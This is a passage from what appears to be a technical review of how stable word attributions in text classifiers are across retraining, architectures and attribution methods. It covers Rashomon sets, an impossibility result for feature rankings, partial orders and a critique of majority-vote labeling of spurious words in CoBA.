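Two runs per classifier give only a rough idea of the variation. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a model for each dataset. The copies differed only in their seed, which determined the order of the training examples, the head's starting values and which units were randomly switched off during training. They kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly and texts that all of those models labeled alike. They scored words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units that contributed to it, working back layer by layer to the words. This method uses no random sampling, so it adds no noise of its own. To measure stability, they correlated each model's scores with the average scores of the other models.

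In one artificial dataset, every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. All the selected RoBERTa models classified the sentences perfectly, and their attributions were almost identical, with nearly all the weight on the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word. The models still made no mistakes, but the correlation between their attributions fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John". The evidence in those sentences is the absence of "John", and attribution methods can only score words that are present.

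A correlation of 0.7 with an average also overstates how similar two individual models are. If all pairs of models are equally similar, the correlation between any two is only about 0.49.

Reruns agreed best when a single word, the name "John", gave the label away, like "Spielberg" in the film reviews. This is a problem for finding shortcuts by looking for disagreement.

Loncour and colleagues found that the task mattered more than the class, and the class more than word order. Their real texts were abstracts of astrophysics and number theory papers, and French press articles that are either news or opinion. They suggest that explanations are more stable for the abstracts because the two fields use very different vocabularies. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in language, text length and pretrained model, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

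Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues had already studied the French articles in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024; first published in French in 2023). They argue that anyone explaining a prediction should report how a word's score is distributed over many equally accurate runs, because there is no reason to prefer one run's explanation over another's. They also trained a logistic regression on linguistic features of the articles. It gave exactly the same explanation every time but was somewhat less accurate.

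How unstable reruns look depends heavily on the measure. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an unstable order for 14.5% of token pairs across five DistilBERT models fine-tuned on SST-2. This sounds milder than Zafar and colleagues' figures because most pairs of tokens in a sentence don't have close attribution scores, while a top-k list depends on the pairs that do.

### Reruns on images and tables

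Similar experiments exist outside text. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, trained image networks repeatedly on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing only the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). They then trained a logistic regression to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If it is right in a share $M$ of cases, the separability of the two networks is $2|M-0.5|$, and the consistency of an architecture is

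$$C = 1 - \text{average of } 2\,|M-0.5| .$$

A consistency of 1 means that the regression does no better than chance, and 0 means that it is always right. For the X-ray network, DenseNet-121, the consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients, so the regression picked the right network about 83% and 92% of the time. For one network trained on digits, ResNet18, the consistency was 0, and for an SVM trained on the same digits it was 0.94.

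These figures show that reruns differ systematically, but they don't measure how large the differences are. Suppose a corner pixel's attribution score is always slightly higher for one network than for the other. The regression could then separate the two networks perfectly even if their most important pixels were the same.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, counted shared features, mostly on tabular data. They compared 24 networks per dataset that differed only in their seed, using plain gradients as attributions. On German Credit, a dataset for predicting credit risk, two networks shared on average 27% of their five most important features for the same applicant. This is only slightly more than the 20% overlap between a single network's explanations for two different applicants.

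German Credit is an extreme case, partly because it has only 800 training examples. Two networks shared 83% of their top five features on Adult, a larger census dataset, and 76% on Taiwanese credit data. For 57% of the German Credit test applicants, at least two of the 24 networks also predicted different labels, compared with 9% on Adult. The German Credit figure therefore can't be taken as typical of networks that make the same predictions. But even identical predictions would not guarantee similar explanations, since Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and have unrelated gradients almost everywhere.

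When Black and colleagues averaged the attributions of several networks, agreement between one such group and another roughly doubled across the datasets as a whole.

### The same model with different methods

Changing only the attribution method can matter as much as retraining the network, or more. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to two text classifiers, DistilBERT and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads text in both directions. The two had similar accuracy on film reviews, with 84% and 83% on SST-2 and 89% and 87% on IMDB.

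Neely and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.87 means that 93.5% of pairs are in the same order. A tau of 0.05 means 52.5%, hardly better than a coin toss. One of the methods, DeepLIFT, credits words for how far they move the network's internal activations away from their values on a neutral reference text. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two ways of approximating Shapley values. Some of the results were:

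| Methods compared | Dataset | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | IMDB | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | SNLI | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | SST-2 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

On SST-2, the choice between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT makes little difference for the LSTM but a very large one for DistilBERT, so the effect of the method can't be measured on one architecture and subtracted on another. The last row is the most worrying because both methods are supposed to approximate the same quantity, which means at least one of them must be a poor approximation on DistilBERT.

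Some of the disagreement is sampling noise. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) used 250 LIME samples per text, and their 2022 version of the experiment used 1,000. On the LSTM, LIME's tau with integrated gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on the long IMDB reviews, as expected if 250 samples had been too few. But it fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on the short SST-2 sentences, so something else about LIME's set-up must have changed as well.

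Kendall's tau, like other rank correlations, is affected by the order of unimportant words. In one SST-2 sentence, almost every method highlighted "technically", but the average tau among the methods was 0.01.

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) applied six attribution methods to a single DistilBERT model trained on SNLI and examined which words each method ranks highest. With integrated gradients, gradient times input, and integrated gradients times input, about 10% of the top four tokens were punctuation. Almost every premise and hypothesis ends in a full stop, so a full stop can hardly help the model choose a label. Kamp and colleagues suspect that these methods locate the right part of the sentence but miss the exact word.

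Noun phrases such as "the ships" give some support to this idea. In nearly 2,000 such two-word phrases, plain gradients put the noun among the top four tokens. In almost half of those phrases, gradient times input chose the determiner ("the") instead. Sorting a model's important words by part of speech, as Jin and colleagues did, could therefore give quite different percentages for the same model depending on the attribution method.

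If the methods often highlight neighboring words, they should agree better on phrases than on single tokens. Kamp and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, on a scale where 0.5 means that two methods highlight nothing in common. For two methods, this score equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity, so the similarities are 0.22 for tokens and 0.38 for phrases.

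Most of that improvement is probably chance, however. Kamp and colleagues compare the 0.61 and 0.69 with random baselines of 0.54 and 0.57, but they computed those baselines for lists of exactly four tokens, and the lists behind the 0.61 and 0.69 are mostly longer. When they shuffled each method's actual scores, the baselines were 0.56 to 0.60 for tokens and 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases. On average, the methods agree only a little more than shuffled scores do. The one clear exception is LIME and a version of SHAP, which both work by removing words and had a Jaccard similarity of 0.56 on tokens.

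Methods can also favor certain positions in the text. In the 2025 experiments on BERT and its successor ModernBERT, Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on random strings of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. The classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at chance. If a method still keeps ranking the same position as most important, the preference must come from the model or the method. Plain gradients had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On ModernBERT, they often ranked the first token highest. Other methods showed a much weaker preference on the same models, so the model can't be the only cause.

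Kamp and colleagues ran ten seeds of each model, so the effect of changing the seed can be compared with the effect of changing the attribution method. They measured how much the distribution of the top token's position differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance between two seeds was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT. Their figures for pairs of methods average 0.19 for BERT and 0.17 for ModernBERT. The larger distances between seeds don't show that seeds matter more, because they pooled all ten seeds before comparing methods, which smooths out some of the differences.

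Attributions varied much less between seeds on a task that the models could learn, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text consisted of three sentences, and Kamp and colleagues recorded which of them contained the top token. The distance between seeds was only 0.03 to 0.15, and LIME was the most consistent method. But part of the improvement comes from having only three sentence positions to choose from instead of 20 token positions.

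### How much is left for architecture?

For DistilBERT, the attribution method seems to matter more than the training run. Two of Kamp and colleagues' methods, applied to the same model, produced lists of tokens with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.22. In Zafar and colleagues' experiment, the lists from two DistilBERT classifiers with different heads had a similarity of 0.74 with integrated gradients and 0.70 with SHAP. The lists in both experiments cover roughly a fifth to a third of the tokens, so the figures are more comparable than most, but the datasets differ. Full retraining would also probably lower the similarity between reruns.

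With the method held fixed, let $S_{AB}$ be the average similarity between a model of architecture $A$ and one of architecture $B$, and let $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BB}$ be the averages between reruns. The part due to architecture is then

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{AA}+S_{BB}) - S_{AB}.$$

Zafar and colleagues' figures give the first half of this formula. With integrated gradients, the similarity between reruns was 0.53 for BERT and 0.40 for RoBERTa, an average of 0.47. So even if architecture made no difference, comparing one BERT with one RoBERTa should give a similarity of only about 0.47.

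They did not compare the networks with each other, so $S_{AB}$ is unknown. If it were 0.35, $\Delta$ would be 0.12, and architecture would explain less than a fifth of the distance between 0.35 and perfect agreement. With SHAP, the reruns have an average similarity of 0.63, so the same $S_{AB}$ would give a $\Delta$ of 0.28, more than two-fifths of the distance. The share that architecture explains therefore depends on the attribution method, and a study would have to report it for each method separately.

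For attention, the average correlation between the 67 language models is 0.76. If the other models are as stable across training runs as Pythia-410M, differences between runs account for about two-fifths of the gap between that average and perfect agreement.

A full answer for text classifiers needs a factorial design, which combines every architecture with every seed and every attribution method. For example, researchers could train four architectures of nearly equal accuracy with ten seeds each and apply six methods to all 40 models. The explanations would have to cover the same texts, limited to those that every model labels alike, and give scores for whole words. Running LIME and SHAP twice on each model would measure their sampling noise. The researchers could then compute the average similarity between explanations when only the seed, only the architecture or only the method changes,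 and compare each average with the similarity expected by chance. Ten seeds give 45 pairs of runs per architecture, but these pairs share models, so the margin of error has to be based on ten independent runs, not 45.

Apparently nobody has published this analysis for text classifiers. Neely and colleagues used two architectures, three seeds and six attribution methods, but they averaged over the seeds and never compared the LSTM's rankings with DistilBERT's. They also drew a separate random sample of 500 test texts for each seed, so comparing the runs would require recomputing the attributions.

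The 2025 experiments by Kamp and colleagues come closest, with two architectures, ten seeds and six methods on the same data. But they compare how often the top token has each position or type across a whole test set. Two models could agree perfectly by this measure without ever choosing the same sentence for the same text, if each chose the first sentence in half of the texts and the last sentence in the other half.

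Repeating the training run takes little computing time, at least for small models. Neely and colleagues needed about three minutes to fine-tune DistilBERT on SST-2 and 24 minutes on IMDB, so ten reruns on both datasets would take under five hours on a single graphics card.

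## Theory: why equally accurate models can rank words differently

Retraining a classifier can produce models that agree on the label of nearly every text but rank the words differently. Noisy attribution methods explain part of this disagreement, but some would remain even if every score were exact, because training data rarely determine a single best model.

The Rashomon set contains all the models that fit about equally well. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is

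$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\},$$

where $f^*$ is the best model in the class. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trace the name to the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film about a crime seen from four perspectives. Some researchers use a relative tolerance instead and admit any model whose loss is below $(1+\varepsilon)L(f^*)$. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, go back to the additive version for cases where the best loss is zero, since a percentage of zero leaves no room for other models.

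Models with nearly equal loss can differ in accuracy. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.49 have almost the same loss on that text, but only the first classifies it correctly. Listing the whole set is also impossible in practice. Li and colleagues cite a count of more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four for just ten yes-or-no features. Studies of text classifiers therefore retrain a model repeatedly, which reaches only the models that the training procedure tends to find.

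### Two words that always occur together

Suppose that "great" and "loved" always occur together in a set of reviews. A review with both words should get a score of 2, and a review with neither should get 0. A linear model adds up a weight for each word that is present. Three such models, with the weight of "great" given first, produce these scores:

| Weights | Both words | "Great" alone | "Loved" alone | Neither |
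|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three models classify every review correctly, as the reviews contain only the "both" and "neither" cases. For a linear model with an empty text as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each word exactly its weight, so the first model ranks "great" first, the second ranks "loved" first, and the third ranks them equally. Each ranking is faithful to its model. For example, deleting "great" from a review lowers the first model's score from 2 to 0 but doesn't change the second model's score.

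The models differ in the middle columns, which cover texts that never occur in the data. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the reviews equally well, including (5, −3), which makes "loved" count against a film.

In this example, the random seed decides the ranking by setting the initial weights. The two words always appear together in the training texts, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays the same. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (1.2, 0.8), and one that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.8, 1.2).

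Real words are rarely perfectly correlated, but they don't need to be. Suppose the best weights are (1, 1), both features have been scaled to a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Shifting weight from one word to the other, to $(1+\delta,\, 1-\delta)$, raises the mean squared error by

$$2\delta^2(1-\rho).$$

With a tolerance of 0.01, $\delta$ can be at most 0.07 if the words are uncorrelated, so every model in the Rashomon set has nearly equal weights. At a correlation of 0.99, $\delta$ can be as large as 0.71. The set then includes a model with weights of 1.71 and 0.29 and another with those weights swapped.

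More data can help, because a larger dataset is more likely to include texts with one word but not the other. On five tabular datasets, Poiret and colleagues found that the SHAP explanations of different good models varied a lot with fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the number grew, but none of these models was a neural network. If two words always appear together in the source of the reviews, collecting more reviews from that source won't separate them.

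### Identical labels and unrelated gradients

The three linear models agree on the score of every review. Two classifiers that agree only on the label can differ much more in how they rank words. Black and colleagues proved how much their plain gradients can differ.

Suppose any classifier labels an input $x$ positive when $h(x) > 0$ and negative when $h(x) < 0$, and let $g$ be any unrelated function that is continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded. Then for any small distance $\varepsilon$, there is another classifier $\hat h$ that gives every input the same label as $h$ but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except within $\varepsilon/2$ of the decision boundary.

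The construction is simple. The boundary of $h$ divides the inputs into regions with one label each. In the positive regions, Black and colleagues shift $g$ up until it lies entirely above zero, and in the negative regions they shift it down until it lies entirely below:

$$\hat h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{where } h \text{ is positive},\\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{where } h \text{ is negative}, \end{cases}$$

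with $c$ a positive constant. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so $\hat h$ keeps the slopes of $g$ and takes its labels from $h$. The two pieces don't meet at the boundary. To join them, Black and colleagues multiply $\hat h$ by a factor that shrinks to zero over the last $\varepsilon/2$ before the boundary. The gradient changes only in that strip, which can be as thin as one likes.

Suppose $h$ labels a review positive because of "great", while $g$ depends only on the embedding of "the". Away from the boundary, the gradient of $\hat h$ is then nonzero only for "the", although $\hat h$ labels every review exactly as $h$ does. This is an extreme case of the flat function on which plain gradients give no credit. The jump at the boundary decides the label, and the slope elsewhere doesn't reflect it. Integrated gradients would do better here if the baseline has the opposite label,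 because the path from the baseline to the review then has to cross the boundary, and "great" gets the credit for the jump.

Low loss doesn't rule out such a classifier either, because the constant $c$ can be large, which makes $\hat h$ both correct and confident wherever $h$ is correct. But the theorem shows only that these pairs exist, not that training finds them. The evidence that trained networks differ in this way comes from the rerun experiments.

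### Why no single ranking fits every model

One might hope to avoid the problem by finding one correct ranking of the words for all good models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that this is impossible under certain conditions. They ask for three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
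- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The main assumption is that for any two features in a correlated group, some good model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. The proof considers one model that ranks "great" above "loved" and another that does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of these words first, say "great". If the ranking is stable, "great" also comes first for the second model. But the second model's attributions put "loved" first, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

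If good models contradict each other, it follows almost immediately that no fixed ranking can match them all, and Caraker and colleagues call this step trivial in an appendix. Their argument for why good models must contradict each other is more informative. Suppose the data treat two features symmetrically, so that exchanging them leaves every model's loss unchanged. Take a model that ranks the first feature higher and swap the roles of the two features inside it. The swapped model is exactly as good and has the opposite ranking, just as (0, 2) is the swapped version of (2, 0). If training also treats the features symmetrically, both orders are equally likely, and any fixed order is wrong for half of the models.

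The swap works for uncorrelated features too, but when features are correlated, their attributions can be far apart with almost no increase in loss, as in the calculation above. Correlation alone doesn't make the ranking unstable, however. Caraker and colleagues retrained gradient-boosted trees on loan data in which an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. The order of the two stayed stable because age contributed about three times as much. "Great" and "loved" may be close to symmetric in film reviews, but many pairs of words that occur together are not.

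They avoid this problem by giving up completeness. They train several models independently, average the attributions and report a tie when neither feature has a clearly higher average. Averaging the three linear models gives (1, 1), a tie between "great" and "loved". With real networks an exact tie almost never occurs, so they test whether the average difference between two features is distinguishable from zero, given how much it varies between models.

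This can take many models. If the true average difference is $\Delta$ and its standard deviation between models is $\sigma$, getting the order right 95% of the time requires about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, that is 120 training runs. Clearer differences need far fewer. On simulated tables, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed order from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%.

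An average describes what training tends to produce, not what a particular model does. The average (1, 1) is wrong about both (2, 0) and (0, 2). Caraker and colleagues accept this, and recommend that anyone debugging a deployed model report that model's own scores with a warning about their instability. (A majority vote is another way to combine several rankings, and it also describes the group instead of any one member.)

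### The test on tokens

Most of the paper's experiments use tabular data, but one uses DistilBERT. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned it five times on 2,000 examples from SST-2, with a different seed each time. They scored each token by the average attention it received across all heads and layers, and checked whether neighboring tokens kept their order. They called a pair unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of the models, which here means in at least one of the five.

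By this standard, 14.5% of the pairs were unstable. The flip rate was 40% for "not" and "bad" and 60% for "particularly" and "sharp". The share of unstable pairs was the same after three passes through the training data as after one, so Caraker and colleagues conclude that the instability is structural rather than a result of short training. But the sample is tiny. A related test used ten sentences with 59 neighboring pairs, and if this test used the same sentences, only eight or nine pairs were unstable.

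In that related test, they added random noise to DistilBERT's attention weights instead of retraining it, and 88% of the pairs became unstable. They interpret this result as reflecting the full Rashomon set, of which ordinary training explores only a part. That goes too far, because a noisy copy belongs to the Rashomon set only if its loss is close to the best, and they don't report the copies' losses.

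Caraker and colleagues say that the token test is preliminary evidence and does not extend their theorem. Attention weights don't satisfy the assumptions behind their numerical results, and token positions don't form correlated groups the way table columns do. A formal result for transformers would need different axioms. The few-line proof still applies to any pair of tokens that two models rank differently, so no fixed order of "not" and "bad" is faithful to all five networks. But the theory doesn't predict which pairs those will be, or how many.

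Another of their tests suggests that correlation between words is not the main cause of disagreement on individual texts. They trained 50 gradient-boosted tree models on word frequencies in newsgroup posts. The top word was unstable across models in 60% of the posts, but only two pairs of words had flip rates above 10%. The less stable pair, "eternal" and "hell", had a correlation of 0.37 and a flip rate of 19%. Most pairs were nearly independent, so the top word probably changes mainly because words have close scores in a particular post.

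### Ranking words only where all good models agree

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, also give up completeness, but they don't average. They state that one feature matters more than another only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees. For the attributions $\phi_i(f,x)$ of a text or other input $x$,

$$i \preceq j \quad\text{if and only if}\quad |\phi_i(f,x)| \le |\phi_j(f,x)| \ \text{ for every } f \in R(\varepsilon).$$

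They compare only features whose attributions have the same sign in all the models. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features are ranked and others are incomparable.

Their motivating example has four inputs and five small neural networks. The first two inputs are correlated and play exactly symmetric roles in the function that generates the data, so neither matters more than the other. The fourth has no effect. Four of the five networks ranked the second input above the first, and so did the averaged attributions, 4.65 to 3.90. The remaining network had the second-lowest test error of the five. Requiring unanimity leaves the first two inputs incomparable, whereas a majority vote would have ranked the second higher. All five networks ranked both inputs above the third, so the partial order keeps that ranking. It omits the fourth input because its sign differs across the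 networks.

Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in their partial order also holds in the ranking from averaged attributions, as long as all the averaged models are in the Rashomon set. If one feature scores higher than another in every model, and each feature's attribution has the same sign across models, then the first also scores higher on average. The partial order ranks fewer pairs of features than the average does.

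The number of surviving relations depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ includes more models, and each added model can only remove relations. Laberge and colleagues recommend plotting this number against $\varepsilon$ and choosing a point where a slightly larger tolerance would barely change it.

In one application, they fitted models to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that people who have been arrested will reoffend. They then compared a young Black defendant who had a high score with an older white defendant who had a low one. Race contributed to the gap in the best-fitting model, but it had a negative contribution in some of the models whose regularized loss was within 2% of the best. The younger defendant's age, 22, was the most important factor in all of these models. The race attribution from the best-fitting model alone would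 therefore have been weak evidence. Because these are models of the scores, they don't settle how COMPAS itself works.

Requiring unanimity can also miss something that all the models have in common. Suppose the three linear models each give a third word, "fun", a weight of 0.5. All three still get most of their score from "great" and "loved" together. But "great" ranks below "fun" in the second model and "loved" ranks below it in the first, so the partial order can't place either word above "fun". Under the rule about signs, both words drop out because each has a score of zero in one model. Scoring the two words as a unit would solve this, since the pair gets 2 and "fun" gets 0.5 in every model. Laberge and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in data on house prices by keeping only one feature from each strongly correlated pair.

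Laberge and colleagues can check agreement efficiently for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for a fine-tuned BERT. One would have to train several BERTs and compare their rankings, and a sample can miss models that rank the words differently. If 10% of good models reverse the order of two words, ten independent runs will still all give the same order 35% of the time.

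### What one model's attribution is evidence of

The claim that "great" matters more than "loved" is true of the (2, 0) model but false of the (0, 2) model, and the reviews don't support it because the two words always occur together. An attribution can therefore be right about the model it explains but wrong about the dataset or other models trained on it. Caraker and colleagues make the same point about published rankings of the cell measurements used to diagnose breast cancer, noting that a ranking based on a single model reflects that model but may not be replicable.

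Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that even a faithful explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. Their solution is to give all models from their procedure the same predetermined library of concepts, way of splitting the output among those concepts, and mask token that stands for a missing word. This makes explanations from different runs comparable, but they can still differ. The (2, 0) and (0, 2) models, for example, would assign different importance to "great" even if both used the same baseline.

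Training on masked text could reduce the disagreement, though. Suppose the linear models were also trained on copies of the positive reviews with one of the two words masked and the target score still 2. The (2, 0) model would then fail whenever "great" was masked. If both kinds of masked copy were equally common, the best linear model would be unique and give the two words equal weight.

One can also see disagreement between attributions as information about the models rather than a fault of the attribution methods. According to Black and colleagues, two networks that make the same prediction but have different attributions probably reach it by different processes. This is true in the two-word example, where the attributions show that the first model will fail on a review with "loved" but not "great". Its accuracy on the training reviews could not show this. A method that gave all three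 models the same scores would hide a real difference in their behavior.

The reply works best for methods that compute exact scores from a model's outputs. It doesn't cover LIME's sampling noise or a method's preference for certain positions in a text. It is weaker for plain gradients, since the theorem shows that they can differ completely without changing any label. It also defends attributions only as descriptions of individual models, so someone who wants to know which words in a dataset predict the label needs evidence from many models.

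Even perfect agreement among models would be evidence about the dataset rather than the task, because a partial order can rank a shared shortcut such as "Spielberg" above words that are relevant to the task.

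## How a majority vote sorts words and what it can infer

CoBA asks for less than unanimity. It labels words by majority vote, and it treats the words that only a minority of models rely on as likely causes of spurious correlations. The rule that Jin and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Train several classifiers on the dataset. Their committee has five: BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa-large and BART-base.
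2. For a given text, compute each classifier's attributions and take its top five words.
3. Count how many of the five lists contain each word.
4. Call a word principal if its count passes a threshold, and call every other word on any of the lists spurious.

Words that appear on no list get neither label. Engineers can also add words to the spurious set by hand, as Jin and colleagues did with a list of gendered words.

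The threshold for a committee of $m$ models is $(m+1)/2$, which is 3 for a committee of five. Jin and colleagues write that a word must appear "more than" the threshold, which would mean four votes, but they also call the method majority voting, and three out of five is already a majority. The calculations below use three votes, with four noted where it makes a difference. Jin and colleagues don't name the attribution method behind the votes in their description of the experiment.

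### A vote on the Nancy Drew review

In the Nancy Drew review, integrated gradients ranked "Nancy" highest for BERT-base. Jin and colleagues see this as the same problem that Wang and Culotta found with "Spielberg". To check, they looked at the IMDB sentences containing "Nancy", but the published sentence reporting the result breaks off after "approximately 70", perhaps because of a stray percent sign in the source file.

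They are also skeptical of "succeeded", which RoBERTa-base favored, because they think it means little in this review. But the reviewer means it as praise, so one could disagree. A vote can't settle this, because it only counts how many models rely on the word.

The paper doesn't give the committee's votes on this review, and RoBERTa-base isn't on the committee. The votes below are invented to show how the rule works:

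| Word | Models that list it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| enjoyed | all five | 5 |
| entertaining | BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa-large | 4 |
| movie | BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT | 3 |
| succeeded | BERT-large, RoBERTa-large | 2 |
| heroine | BERT-base, RoBERTa-large | 2 |
| really | BERT-large, DistilBERT | 2 |
| values | RoBERTa-large, BART-base | 2 |
| Nancy | BERT-base | 1 |
| role | DistilBERT | 1 |
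| family, few, girls | BART-base | 1 each |

With a threshold of three votes, "enjoyed", "entertaining" and "movie" are principal and the other nine words are spurious. The rule correctly marks "Nancy" as spurious. But it also marks "succeeded" and "heroine" as spurious, though they are arguably reasons to call the review positive, and it treats "movie" as crucial to the label. With a threshold of four votes, "movie" becomes spurious too.

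A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses the word labels to rewrite the review. It splits the review into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Nancy Drew | is | a heroine". It changes the principal triples so that the review gets the opposite sentiment label, leaves the spurious triples as they are, and turns the result back into prose. The new text should be a negative review that still mentions Nancy Drew, so training a classifier on it should weaken the link between her name and positive reviews.

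A triple that contains any spurious word counts as spurious, even if it also contains a principal word. In the invented vote, "I | really enjoyed | this movie" would therefore stay unchanged because it contains "really", and the supposedly negative review would still open with a statement that the reviewer enjoyed the film.

### The vote measures how widely models rely on a word

Jin and colleagues reason that a word important only to certain models isn't universally significant and may therefore induce spurious correlations. This works for a shortcut that one or two models have learned, but if most of the committee has learned it, the majority vote labels it principal.

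Suppose that each model has the same probability $p$ of including a word in its top five, and that the votes are independent. The probability that the word wins a majority is then

$$P(\text{3 or more votes}) = \sum_{v=3}^{5}\binom{5}{v}\,p^{v}(1-p)^{5-v}.$$

For four values of $p$, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| $p$ | No votes | 1 or 2 votes (spurious) | 3 or more votes (principal) |
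|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 67% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 31% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.03% | 6% | 94% |

If "Spielberg" has a probability of 0.8, the rule labels it principal 94% of the time, or 74% if it requires four votes. The rule labels a genuine word with a probability of 0.3 spurious 67% of the time. A genuine word could plausibly have such a low probability, because a long, enthusiastic review may contain a dozen words of praise and each model can select only five words.

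More models make these errors more certain. With 25 independent models and a threshold of 13 votes, the shortcut gets a majority more than 99.9% of the time, and the genuine word is labeled spurious 98% of the time. This follows the logic of Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a large jury is almost always right if each juror is independently right more than half the time, and almost always wrong if each is right less than half the time. The vote can separate genuine words from shortcuts only if each model is more than 50% likely to vote for a genuine word and less than 50% likely to vote for a shortcut.

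A majority is therefore evidence that a word is genuine only if shortcuts appear on the lists less often than genuine words do. If a genuine word has a 0.6 probability of appearing on each list and a shortcut has a 0.3 probability, the genuine word is about four times as likely to win a majority. If shared shortcuts also have a probability of 0.6, they win as often as genuine words do, so a majority is not evidence either way.

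Shortcuts may also be rare, which would make the "spurious" label less reliable. With the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, a shortcut is about twice as likely as a genuine word to get this label. But if a review contains four genuine words for every shortcut, about two-thirds of the words labeled spurious will be genuine.

There is some experimental evidence that the words a committee disagrees on can be the ones that matter most. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) examines 98 posts on which one of three text classifiers was wrong but their combined decision was right. When the researchers removed from each post the five words whose attributions differed most between the two correct classifiers and the incorrect one, the combined decision remained correct in only 41.8% of cases. It remained correct in 85.7% when they removed five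 words that were important to all three classifiers, and in 88.4% when they removed five random words.

This result counts against treating a lack of consensus as a warning sign. The words that all three classifiers relied on made hardly more difference than random ones. But the result doesn't show that minority words are genuine, because the divisive words were important to two of the three classifiers and would often have won a majority. The two correct classifiers could also have been right because of a shortcut.

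Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can outvote an unusually robust model, although they saw no extreme cases in their experiments. For example, if four models rely on "Spielberg" and one has learned to ignore the name, the four outvote the better model. They suggest giving more reliable models more weight. That would help only if reliability is measured on data where the shortcut fails, since the four models may well be more accurate on ordinary test reviews.

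The hand-written list is CoBA's only protection against a shared shortcut, and it works only for shortcuts an engineer already knows about. If the engineer adds "Spielberg" to the spurious set, every triple with the name stays in the rewritten review, however many models voted for it.

### Why the votes are not independent

All five classifiers learn from the same reviews. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Spielberg's name goes with praise in those reviews, and that each model has an 80% chance of listing the name if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Before we see any votes, the probability that a given model lists "Spielberg" is 42.5%. Once one model has listed it, the probability that a second will rises to 76%, because the first vote suggests that the name does go with praise in the reviews.

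All five models list the name in 16% of such cases, about twelve times as often as they would if their votes were independent. Almost all of these unanimous votes come from datasets with the coincidence, so a unanimous vote here is strong evidence of a shortcut.

The usual way to express this loss of independence is an effective number of votes. If every pair of votes has a correlation of $\rho$, the share of votes that a word gets varies as much as it would with

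$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. In the Spielberg example, $\rho$ is 0.58, so the five models are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. Adding models gives a better estimate of how many models rely on the word in this dataset, but it doesn't show whether the dataset is misleading.

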